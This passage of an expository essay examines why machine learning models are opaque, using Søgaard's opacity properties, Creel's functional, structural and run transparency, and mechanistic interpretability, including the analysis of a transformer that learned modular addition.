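Søgaard then asks which properties of a network are enough to make it opaque. He starts from a model that everyone regards as transparent, adds one property, and considers whether the result is opaque. Removing a property from an opaque network would not answer the question, because something else might still be making the network opaque.

His starting models are a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes counts how often each fact goes with each outcome in past data, and combines these frequencies as if the facts were independent. If the starting model already has the property, that settles the matter, because the model is transparent anyway. These are his results:

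| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a sliding scale) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity (effects that are not simply proportional) | No | No |
| Instrumentality (parameters with no assigned meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (training on small batches, in some order) | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

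A decision tree with a million nested questions would be too large for anyone to follow. Naive Bayes has the same problem when it classifies long film reviews. Someone can explain the result for a short review by saying that four positive words outweigh two negative ones, but a long review has too many relevant words to keep in mind. Training stays transparent, because each parameter is a simple frequency that anyone could recompute from the data.

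Using continuous quantities does not by itself make a model opaque. Naive Bayes works with probabilities, which vary continuously, and a decision tree can test whether an income is above 30,000 without becoming hard to understand.

**Nonlinearity.** One of his small decision trees puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. The effect of color depends on shape, so the rule is nonlinear, but a child could learn it. The most common nonlinear function in neural networks changes slope at a threshold, as income tax does in a simple tax system.

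**Instrumentality.** A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no harder to understand than mass, which is volume multiplied by density. Combinations of hundreds of inputs are hard to understand, but Søgaard attributes this difficulty to size.

**Incrementality.** A network's random starting weights could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, be identical to the weights of another, trained network. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to read, so training history makes no difference to inference-opacity. It does matter for explaining where the weights came from. Even a network with only two weights is training-opaque if thousands of examples adjusted them in an order that nobody recorded. Some incremental methods avoid this problem, such as ID5R, which builds the same decision tree whatever the order of the examples.

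One objection is that networks are opaque because they have all of these properties together. Søgaard answers that some networks lack one or two of them, and that people can read some small models that are both instrumental and incremental. He has found no small model of any kind that is inference-opaque, and he offers the bold hypothesis that none exist.

### Whether size is enough

A model can be huge and still have a short description. Suppose a decision tree checks the last 30 months of a borrower's record, one month at a time, and refuses anyone with an odd number of missed payments. The tree needs 2³⁰ endpoints, more than a billion, to express a rule that fits in one sentence. An expert reading the branches one by one would probably never notice the rule. If someone told her the rule, the tree would stop being opaque to her, even though it would be just as large.

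So size alone makes a model opaque only to a reader who has nothing but the full printout. Søgaard's definition mentions inspection, but he doesn't say how much of it an expert may do, or with what help. His argument is easier to defend if it covers only models with no short equivalent, and he does stress that many problems have no solution that uses only a few facts. But it is hard to tell which models those are. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can compute something's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A failure to find a short description of a network is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Whether researchers can find such descriptions for real networks is an empirical question.

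An approximate description may be easier to find. Søgaard compares such a description to a summary of a novel, where a shorter summary leaves out more and is more likely to mislead. Researchers can sometimes delete 19 of every 20 weights in a network with little loss of performance. For the bank's network, that would leave 50,000 weights, which is still far too many for a person to read.

Conversely, people may be unable to follow a small system. Beisbart mentions the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules about their neighbors. Despite the simple rules, it can be very hard to understand why a pattern turned out as it did many steps later. The Game of Life is not a learned model, so it does not refute Søgaard's hypothesis, but it suggests that there are other ways to measure size than counting parameters. Humphreys was concerned with the number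 of steps, and a short rule can generate any number of them.

Burrell's two models raise a doubt about instrumentality. The spam filter has a weight for each of many hundreds of words, but a reader who wonders about "guarantee" can look up its weight. She can't do the same in the handwriting network, because its hidden units do not stand for anything she could name. Søgaard would presumably say that each unit combines too many pixels, which is again a matter of size. That may be right, but whether a model's parts have nameable meanings still seems to affect how large it can get before people lose track of it. A property can matter in this way without being enough on its own, and his test would not detect it. The test also relies on his and other researchers' judgment about which models are easy to follow. Researchers could ask people in an experiment to predict what each model would do.

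Søgaard argues that people, who are often the alternative to an opaque network, are even more opaque. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose past patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnea in another patient with bushy eyebrows, neither she nor the patient can tell whether the eyebrows influenced her. Similarly, a loan officer who had met several defaulters from one street might not know whether that influenced a decision about another applicant who lived there. The bank can print out every calculation its network made about an applicant and, if it decides to in advance, record the network's entire training. It has no way to do either for the loan officer.

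## The view that transparency has three separate forms

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes knowing what a program did on a particular run from knowing what rule it follows, and argues that a person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. For example, a bank that prints out every calculation its network made about an applicant may still not know what rule the network follows.

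Creel's main concern is science. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, software has to discard all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions that the detectors register each second. Physicists there were considering using neural networks for this, and some disliked the idea because nobody would be able to reconstruct why a network had kept one collision and discarded another. Humphreys had concluded that where scientists cannot eliminate opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks Humphreys gives up too early, because one kind of transparency may be enough for the task. Often the task is to catch artifacts, which are results that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted.

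### The rule, the code and the run

Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs. For the scorecard, these are the points table and the cutoff. Creel's example of a system without it is a climate model assembled from smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. When the smaller models don't fit together, programmers add kludges, local patches that make the whole model run but have no basis in climate science. Enough kludges can change what the model computes, so a scientist who knows the simple description of it may not know its actual algorithm. Some programs have no simple description to begin with. In genetic programming, a computer repeatedly recombines and mutates pieces of competing programs and keeps the ones that perform best, and the final program may be too long and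 unintuitive for anyone to understand.

Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements the algorithm. Programmers can code the same algorithm in many ways, some of which fail without warning. Suppose the bank's scorecard program stores incomes as text. Computers usually compare text character by character, so the program ranks 9000 above 30000 and awards 60 points to someone who earns 9,000. The resulting score looks ordinary. Creel describes a similar problem in the programming language Python, whose ready-made integration functions may accept a type of data and return a number without doing the calculation the programmer intended.

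She also gives an example from cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the accelerating expansion of the universe, discovered coding errors by comparing two programs that should have given the same results. Creel identifies the programs as CLASS and CAMB, two standard packages, and writes that cosmologists had been unaware of the errors. But in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, Krause, Eifler and colleagues (2017) report comparing two larger programs, one that calls CLASS and one that calls CAMB, and do not say the errors were in CLASS or CAMB themselves.

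Their method is still a good example of how to find structural faults without reading every line. They compared intermediate results, such as distances, as well as the final ones. They also varied 27 parameters one at a time, and kept correcting and refining until CLASS and CAMB agreed closely. Such a comparison can only expose mistakes that the programs don't share. Both use the same fitting formula for how matter clusters, so the comparison would not have revealed an error in that formula.

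Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and input data. Creel's example is a telescope that hangs from a balloon and measures faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that height, cosmic rays can flip bits, the ones and zeros in the telescope's memory, and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal these errors. The scientists use special circuits that resist bit flips and can detect and repair any that occur.

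The same thing could in principle happen to a loan application. With a correct record, the applicant would score 580, which a computer stores as 512 + 64 + 4. If the bit worth 64 flipped, her score would become 516 and the bank would refuse her. Anyone who later redid the sum would get 580, and without a record of the original run they would not know why she had been refused. Airliners carry flight recorders for this reason. Schliesser notes that language models have no equivalent, so investigators may be unable to tell which instructions or internal states caused a failure.

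### Why a full trace can miss the algorithm

In 2004 Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine every step. Creel replies that speed is not what makes programs opaque. A computer adds two numbers too fast for anyone to watch, but a programmer can understand the sum afterwards from the code and the logs. The number of steps is a bigger obstacle. The bank's network has a million weights, so one prediction takes about a million multiplications. A clerk who needed ten seconds for each would finish in about 350 eight-hour days. For a language model with ten billion weights, the same clerk would need roughly 9,500 years to trace one word of its reply.

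A person could in principle trace any program, but doing so may take longer than a lifetime. Creel's more important objection is that even a finished trace may not reveal the algorithm, because a person can check each step without seeing how the steps work together or how much each contributed. The super-scientist Susan was in this position. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) attributes part of this problem in machine learning to a lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

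*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers a more practical test. A model passes if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel prefers this to Humphreys's version but objects that one easy path doesn't make a whole system transparent. If someone leaves the income field blank, the bank's network might return an error message after a single step. Anyone could follow that step without learning how the network treats a completed application. A person also couldn't follow every path, because the possible inputs are endless. Creel thinks people need a map of the system's parts and how they interact.

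This criticism is stronger against Humphreys's talk of slowing a computation down than against his later definition, which requires knowledge of all the relevant "elements" of a process. Creel treats the two as equivalent because Humphreys still describes steps when he explains the later definition. But Zednik reads "elements" broadly enough to include high-level representations and even reasons. On that reading, how the steps work together could be a relevant element, and someone who had only the trace would then not meet the definition.

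### Knowing what every neuron does

Creel applies the argument to neural networks. Someone who had a network's weights and a new image could work out how each of the network's thousands of artificial neurons responds to the image, and so predict how the network will classify it. But they would still not know why the network classifies images successfully. They would lack functional transparency, because they would understand the training procedure but not how the learned algorithm produces its results.

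A network of three neurons can show how this can happen. Each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The network's inputs are whether a loan applicant has missed a payment and whether she has an overdraft, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Neuron A outputs 1 if at least one of these is true, and neuron B outputs 1 if both are. The last neuron subtracts B's output from A's, and the bank refuses the loan if the result is 1.

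The applicant's file shows a missed payment and no overdraft. A outputs 1, B outputs 0, and the bank refuses her. The network refuses people who have a missed payment or an overdraft but not both, so it would accept her if she opened an overdraft. The trace of her case is complete, but someone who read only that trace could think the missed payment simply counted against her. An analyst could discover the rule by working through all four combinations of facts. That would be impractical for a network with many inputs, so the analyst would need another method, such as mechanistic interpretability.

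Boge agrees that the kinds of opacity Creel describes occur in AI but thinks that AI adds a further dimension of its own. Creel may not have to disagree, because she applies "functional transparency" to both the training procedure and the learned algorithm, and encourages others to add finer distinctions.

### Whether the three forms are independent

Creel calls the three forms "dissociable", meaning that a person can have any one without the others. The applicant's case supports part of this claim. If the bank sends her the points table, she knows the algorithm but has seen neither the code nor her file. If it sends only the file, she can spot the false entry without knowing how many points each entry is worth. And the bank could know both the table and the code and still miss the flipped bit.

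Structural transparency is harder to separate from knowledge of the algorithm. It means knowing how the code implements the algorithm, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without knowing which algorithm it is. A contractor might know that one part of the bank's software reads the file, another assigns points and a third adds them up, without having seen the points table. But Creel counts this as only partial structural transparency, and her argument that structural transparency doesn't guarantee knowledge of the algorithm seems to rely on this partial form.

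There is also some dependence in the other direction. If the program compares incomes as text, the bank's managers are wrong about which algorithm it carries out, because they know only the rule they wanted. Somebody must read the code or test the program to learn which rule it follows. The applicant can then be told the answer, so she can have functional transparency without the other two forms, but only because someone else checked the program.

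### Marr's levels

Creel's scheme draws on the work of David Marr, a vision researcher who distinguished three levels at which people can understand an information-processing system. The highest level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the system represents information, and the lowest is the physical hardware. Creel likens functional transparency to the middle level and run transparency to the lowest. Neither structural transparency nor Marr's highest level has a counterpart in the other scheme. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) suggests that Lipton's categories, too, are roughly a modern version of Marr's levels.

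Zednik uses all three levels and places the loan applicant at the highest. For him, asking why a system does what it does means asking which regularity in the world its behavior tracks. He illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It seemed to work, but the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. An engineer might know that the network measured the brightness of the sky, how its code did so and what happened in every run. She still wouldn't know why this had worked unless she also knew how the weather differed between the two sets of photographs.

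### Two methods and what they supply

Creel tests her scheme on two methods that computer scientists have used to make learned models less opaque. One is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, a post-hoc method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain a single prediction of any model. To explain how a model classified a piece of text, LIME deletes words at random, submits each altered text to the model and records the outputs. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, that imitates the model, f, for texts close to the original. The fit minimises

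Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered text and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original. A limit on the number of words in the sum keeps it short enough to read. The words with the largest weights make up the explanation.

In a medical example, the explanation for a flu diagnosis lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues also examined a model that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It correctly classified 94% of posts it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the headers and were unrelated to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

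Creel says LIME gives partial functional transparency, since it picks out the parts of the algorithm that matter for one decision. She also admits that the original model never computes the simple sum that LIME reports, and she calls the result an "ersatz explanation". These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. If functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system runs, then finding a different algorithm that produces similar answers for similar inputs does not provide it. Zednik's classification seems better here, because he treats LIME as a way to describe what a system does, and sometimes why, and looks to other methods to find out how.

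For example, if someone applied LIME to the three-neuron network by deleting facts from the applicant's file, it would correctly attribute the refusal to the missed payment. It would not reveal the actual rule, because deleting facts never tests what happens when an overdraft is added. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum may not be faithful if a model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case being explained. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling makes the explanations uncertain.

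The other method is the visualization technique behind Google's DeepDream. The researchers started with random noise and repeatedly altered it, keeping the changes that made the network rate the image as more like a particular object, such as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the arms lifting them. The researchers suspected that the training images had never included a dumbbell without an arm. Creel notes that the usual remedy is to retrain the network, here perhaps with pictures of dumbbells on their own, because it is difficult to tell which group of neurons to change.

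According to Creel, visualization provides run transparency because it revealed something about the training data. But LIME also revealed something about the training data when it exposed the word "Posting". People can evidently learn about the data, the learned algorithm or both from either method, so it may be better to classify what someone learned on a given occasion than to assign each method to one form of transparency.

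### Facts that are not in the run

Creel also treats training images as part of a run of the finished network. This may seem odd, but she could reply that training is itself a run of a program, with the images as its input data. Her example of risk scores in American courts is harder to defend. Some of these courts use scores that count a person's previous arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, people who have behaved identically will get different scores. Creel classes this as a matter of run transparency, arguing that nobody could discover it from the algorithm or the code.

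A perfect record of the run would show that the defendant's file contained three arrests and that the program counted three. No inspection of the computer would reveal how the police came to make those arrests, because that is a fact about policing. Creel recognises that an investigator has to know how the data were collected, but that knowledge goes beyond her definition of run transparency.

The applicant's false record raises the same difficulty, because the bank could have all three forms of transparency and still not know that she had paid. It seems clearer to limit run transparency to what happened in the machine, and to treat how the data relate to the world as a separate question. That question is close to the one about the tanks, which Zednik places at Marr's highest level.

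### How the schemes fit together

Creel deliberately leaves out secrecy and lack of expertise because she is interested in what puzzles skilled people who already have access. She quotes Burrell on opacity by scale, and her scheme therefore complements Burrell's. Secrecy may keep the applicant from understanding the bank's scorecard in any of Creel's three senses, even if the bank understands it in all of them.

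But the overlap with opacity by scale is only partial, because an error in how a program compares incomes can go unnoticed even in a short scorecard that learned nothing from data. Søgaard's two kinds of opacity fit more neatly within Creel's scheme, since both concern functional transparency in her broad sense, one for the learned algorithm and the other for the training that produced it. The table compares the four schemes and lists the lack of each of Creel's three forms of transparency.

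| Scheme and category | Who lacks knowledge | Of what | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell: secrecy | Outsiders | What the operator knows and withholds | An order to disclose, or a trusted auditor |
| Burrell: lack of expertise | People without technical training | What the available code or documents mean | Education, or an expert who reads them on the person's behalf |
| Burrell: scale | Everyone, including experts with full access | What a learned model does, in terms a person can follow | A shorter or more meaningful description, if one exists |
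| Humphreys: epistemic opacity | A particular agent at a particular time | Any relevant element of the process | Whatever is missing, such as documents, training or time |
| Humphreys: essential epistemic opacity | Any agent of a given nature, such as a human | Elements that such an agent could never know | Nothing for that process, though a transparent process might answer the same question |
| Creel: no functional transparency | Skilled creators and users | Which algorithm the system carries out | A high-level account of the rule |
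| Creel: no structural transparency | Skilled creators and users | How the code brings the algorithm about | A map of the code, or comparison with a second program |
| Creel: no run transparency | Skilled creators and users | What happened on one occasion | Logs, stored inputs and hardware that detects faults |
| Søgaard: inference-opacity | Experts who inspect the model | Why, in general, an input leads to an output | A smaller model that approximates the original |
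| Søgaard: training-opacity | Experts who inspect the model | How the training data produced the weights | A full record of training, or a method unaffected by the order of the data |

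## The view that mechanistic interpretability can recover the learned algorithm

A printout of every weight in the bank's network does not show how the network decides, but a shorter description might. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such a description by experiment. Defenders of this approach hold that a trained network contains a learned algorithm, that researchers can work out what it is, and that people can then understand it. If they are right, mechanistic interpretability could remove opacity by scale, at least for experts with access to the model.

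### What explanations of single outputs leave out

Most research on explaining AI deals with one output at a time. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, because each method answers a particular person's question in a particular situation. They accept that the answers are often useful. LIME helps people judge which of two models is better, and other methods can show a rejected loan applicant which change to her application would have got it approved. But they argue that no collection of such answers explains how the whole system works, so nobody can use them to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar case.

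Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A post-hoc explanation could correctly highlight the label as the part of the picture that mattered, but it would not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and written text, which explained the mistake and made the effect of other labels easy to predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness.

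After seeing the model fail on the labelled apple, a tester could have tried labels on other objects without looking inside the model. But someone must first think of trying a label, and there are too many possible pictures to test them all. This argument for looking inside is weaker for systems as small as the three-neuron network that refuses people with either a missed payment or an overdraft, but not both, because a tester can try every input.

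### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study trained networks as biologists study living things, which nobody designed part by part either. Three of the biologists' strategies carry over. Decomposition divides what the system does into smaller tasks. Localization assigns each task to a part of the system. Recomposition puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the original behavior.

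Chris Olah and colleagues used all three on InceptionV1, an image classifier, to find out how it detects curves. For each neuron in the early layers, they generated an image that made the neuron respond as strongly as possible, then labelled the neurons and sorted them into families. They traced the connections backwards from the neurons that seemed to detect curves, and found that simple edge detectors feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. They also tested the curve detectors with artificial curves, to check whether they recognised curves in general or only particular curved objects. The responses stayed the same when the colour and fill changed.

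For the recomposition, one of the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the team's description. The handmade curve detectors responded to test images much as the originals did.

The curve circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, too many for anyone to understand one at a time, but a few English sentences describe what the circuit does. Kästner and Crook explain that patterns often recur within a network, so one description may cover a whole family of neurons. When critics point to GPT-3, an older language model with 175 billion parameters, Kästner and Crook likewise reply that researchers look for patterns and do not have to examine every parameter.

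This is good evidence that a large part of a network can have a short description, but not that whole networks do. Rabiza (2024) points out in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that InceptionV1 has between five and six million parameters, so the curve circuit is only about 1% of it. Knowing how the network detects a curve also explains little about how it tells a cat from a dog.

Rabiza defends the same three strategies and responds to an objection from philosophers of science that a mechanism in biology consists of physical parts, whereas a neural network is a mathematical object that could run on many kinds of hardware. He replies that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which describes what the parts do and deliberately leaves out the physical details. This omission seems harmless for most questions about a lending decision.

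Another objection is that biologists still do not understand the brain after decades of work. Kästner and Crook's answer is perhaps the best general reason for optimism about networks. A neuroscientist can record from only a small part of a brain, imprecisely, and can rarely repeat an experiment under identical conditions. A researcher with a trained network has every connection weight, can run the same input repeatedly, and can change any part by any amount and observe all the consequences.

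### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Researchers use the word "mechanistic" loosely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

- A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself and not the system around it. At the bank, this covers how the network turns a file into a prediction. It leaves out the software that compares the prediction with the bank's limit, and the database that supplied the false entry.
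- An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist. Suppose someone says that the aether pushed a bottle, which knocked a pen off the desk. The story has causes and effects in the right order, but there is no aether. LIME seems to fail this test, because it explains a network by a simple sum that the network never computes.
- A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. The law that metals expand when heated predicts that a hot rod will be longer, but does not say how it happens. The mechanism is that heated atoms vibrate more and so move further apart on average.
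- A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. If a researcher claims that certain neurons carry the information about missed payments, then altering those neurons should change the predictions for people who missed one.

The definition also leads to a stricter idea of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A list of the three-neuron network's four inputs and outputs is behaviorally faithful, but it leaves out neurons A and B. The list might be enough for the applicant, but it would not be enough for an engineer who wants to repair the network.

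### How researchers find an algorithm

The three-neuron network is small enough to show the whole method. Suppose a researcher has the network but does not know its rule or what its neurons do.

She begins by recording activations, the values that the neurons output for different files:

| Facts in the file | Neuron A | Neuron B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Lend |
| Missed payment only | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
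| Overdraft only | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Lend |

Next she proposes which features A and B represent. A seems to stand for "at least one black mark" and B for "two black marks". In a larger network, a feature is usually a pattern across many neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Then she connects the features into a circuit by looking at the weights. A pushes the last neuron towards refusal and B pushes it away. So she hypothesizes that the network refuses anyone with a black mark unless B cancels the refusal.

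So far she has only an interpretation that fits the records. To test it, she forces B to output 0 whatever the file contains. Her hypothesis predicts that the network will now refuse people with both black marks and that the other three decisions will stay the same, and this is what happens. If B had merely correlated with the facts and no later part of the network had used it, forcing it to 0 would have changed nothing, and she would have had to give up her hypothesis.

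The researcher can also force B from 0 to 1. The applicant's file shows only a missed payment, so B outputs 0. If the researcher changes that output to 1, the network treats the applicant as though she also had an overdraft, and lends. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that activity represents something only if it carries the information, the network uses it, and changing the activity can make the network wrong, as it does here.

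### The network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues recovered nearly everything about how a small network does arithmetic. The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, and they trained it to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, totals wrap around to 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which wraps around to 7. They trained it on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

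Nobody told the network how to add. It learned to treat each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The first layer turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, which are points on a circle. The middle layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

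These give the angle of the sum without the network ever having computed a + b as an ordinary number. The circle also takes care of the clock arithmetic, since a full turn leads back to the same point. Finally, the network gives a score to every possible answer c from 0 to 112:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The correct answer gets the highest score because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this is a whole number only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113. With inputs of 100 and 20, the answer 7 makes a + b − c exactly 113, and no other answer from 0 to 112 makes it a multiple of 113.

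With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores almost 1 at one frequency scores much lower at some of the others. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

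### How the researchers checked

The first clue was that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the first layer, and later layers made significant use of only five. The researchers then examined the ten signals that the final layer reads, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas for the sum of two angles accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in each signal. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation.

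A good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss. Loss is a measure of error that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer.

| Intervention | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | Rose 3%, with no change in accuracy |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | Rose significantly |
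| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | Fell 70% |
| Keep only the ten signals | Fell 50% |
| Delete the ten signals | Rose to 5.27, where random guessing would give 4.73 |

The network's performance depended on the parts in the description, and it improved when the researchers removed the rest. The removed parts were presumably noise, some of it left over from an earlier stage of training.

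They also found that the network began learning the algorithm for addition long before it did well on pairs it had not seen, which no test of its answers could have revealed. For thousands of passes through the training data, the network got its training examples right but did badly on unseen pairs. After around 10,000 passes it suddenly became almost perfect on those too, an effect known as grokking. The researchers deleted the five frequencies at different points in training and measured how much this hurt the network on its training examples. From about pass 1,400 it hurt more and more, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with the algorithm. The sudden improvement came later, while the network was discarding what it had memorised.

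The description is imperfect because the simple formulas fit 79 of the neurons less well and the five waves account for only 95% of the variation in the scores. But it explains how the network gets its answers, why they are right and what will happen if someone changes a part. By a reasonable standard, the network is no longer opaque to a person who has read the analysis.

### How much one success supports

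The case shows that researchers can recover at least some learned algorithms, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so whenever they like. Addition modulo 113 has a single exact answer and well-understood mathematics, and the researchers could run the network on every possible input. None of this is true of predicting default. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks.

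An analysis of one network does not establish how another works. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that different training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. Kästner and Crook hope that insights will carry over between similar systems, and sometimes they do. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports finding the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But a bank that retrained its network could not assume that the old description still applied.

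How complicated a learned algorithm looks can depend heavily on the researcher's tools. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the apparent mess came from the analysis. Earlier researchers had looked for waves along the ordinary order of the numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), but the network orders them as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for instance, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6, so one can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. In this order the waves are few and clear, and they show that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

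So a network can look hopelessly complicated until someone tries the right concepts. This supports a reply to Boge, who worries that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network has learned. Kästner and Crook expect scientists to invent the missing concepts, as they have before. But the right order for multiplication was already in the textbooks, which may not describe whatever the bank's network has found in the bank's records of past borrowers.

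Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network depends on it and humans could never understand it. They call the assumption that alien concepts are rare or unimportant the principle of explanatory optimism, and acknowledge that they offer no argument for it. Mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this assumption is true. The successes so far are some evidence that it is, though researchers start with the networks they have the best chance of understanding.

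It can also be hard to tell whether an explanation is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two analyses of one model that both seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. One, from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), built on the work on addition. An explanation can pass some tests and still be wrong, so researchers have to look for an experiment in which the rival explanations predict different results.

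### The method in Creel's terms

Anyone who has a network's weights can follow each multiplication, so the weights already provide a bare structural trace. Mechanistic interpretability aims for functional transparency, which means knowing which algorithm the network carries out. Nanda and colleagues achieved this for addition. They also showed which layers carry out which steps, turning the trace into an explanation of how the parts implement the algorithm. Following one input, such as 100 and 20, through the circuit adds part of run transparency. It shows what each part did on that occasion, but not whether a bit flipped in the hardware or somebody typed in the wrong number.

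Rabiza, by contrast, thinks that taking a network apart improves structural transparency but may not deliver the other two forms. Creel had doubted even the structural benefit, arguing that a map of parts as small and numerous as neurons would not be enough. Rabiza replies that researchers can now map larger units, such as circuits.

His caution about functional transparency is fair when an analysis is unfinished. Someone could label A and B correctly and still not notice that the network refuses people with exactly one black mark. But a finished analysis includes how the parts combine, so it describes the algorithm. The disagreement seems to be about how often researchers finish the analysis.

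### What the method needs

An outside tester can learn something from a model's inputs and outputs alone, but mechanistic interpretability requires access to the weights and the ability to record and change the model's internal activity. The refused applicant has none of these, and a bank that rents its model may not have them either. The method therefore cannot remove secrecy, and outsiders cannot use it until a court, a regulator or the owner lifts that secrecy. A trusted auditor with full access could use it on the public's behalf.

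Understanding its results also takes expertise. The account of the addition network is complete and public, but it is opaque to anyone who doesn't know what a cosine is. Rabiza hopes that researchers can describe a mechanism at several levels, with the details for engineers and a simple outline for everyone else, though he wants studies of how well people understand such accounts. The outline would have to leave things out, and the applicant would rely on an expert to choose what to omit.

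Expert knowledge may still help people who never read the analysis. Kästner and Crook suggest that the public often trusts a technology because it believes someone understands it deeply. For large networks that belief may currently be false, and they think mechanistic interpretability could make it true. They admit the work takes a lot of money, skill and time, and that for many systems it may not be worth it. Where the stakes are high, they see some advantage in the delay this work would cause. If developers had to explain a system's mechanism to some degree before anyone could use it, slow political institutions would have more time to respond.

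The bank's scorecard has no hidden algorithm for mechanistic interpretability to recover, because people wrote its rule and the points table gives it in full.

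## The view that a refused applicant needs reasons, not mechanisms

Suppose a researcher tells the applicant that the three-neuron network refuses people who have a missed payment or an overdraft but not both. The applicant can now work out the network's answer for any file, so it is no longer opaque to her. But she still doesn't know why a bank would use such a rule.

On one view, a refused applicant is owed reasons for the decision, and removing opacity does not supply them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the people who build a system, who need to know whether it works as intended, with the people subject to its decisions, who may care more about whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently next time.

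### Clear rules that make no sense

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that calls for explanation usually treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them in practice. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot sensibly explain why they should predict anything.

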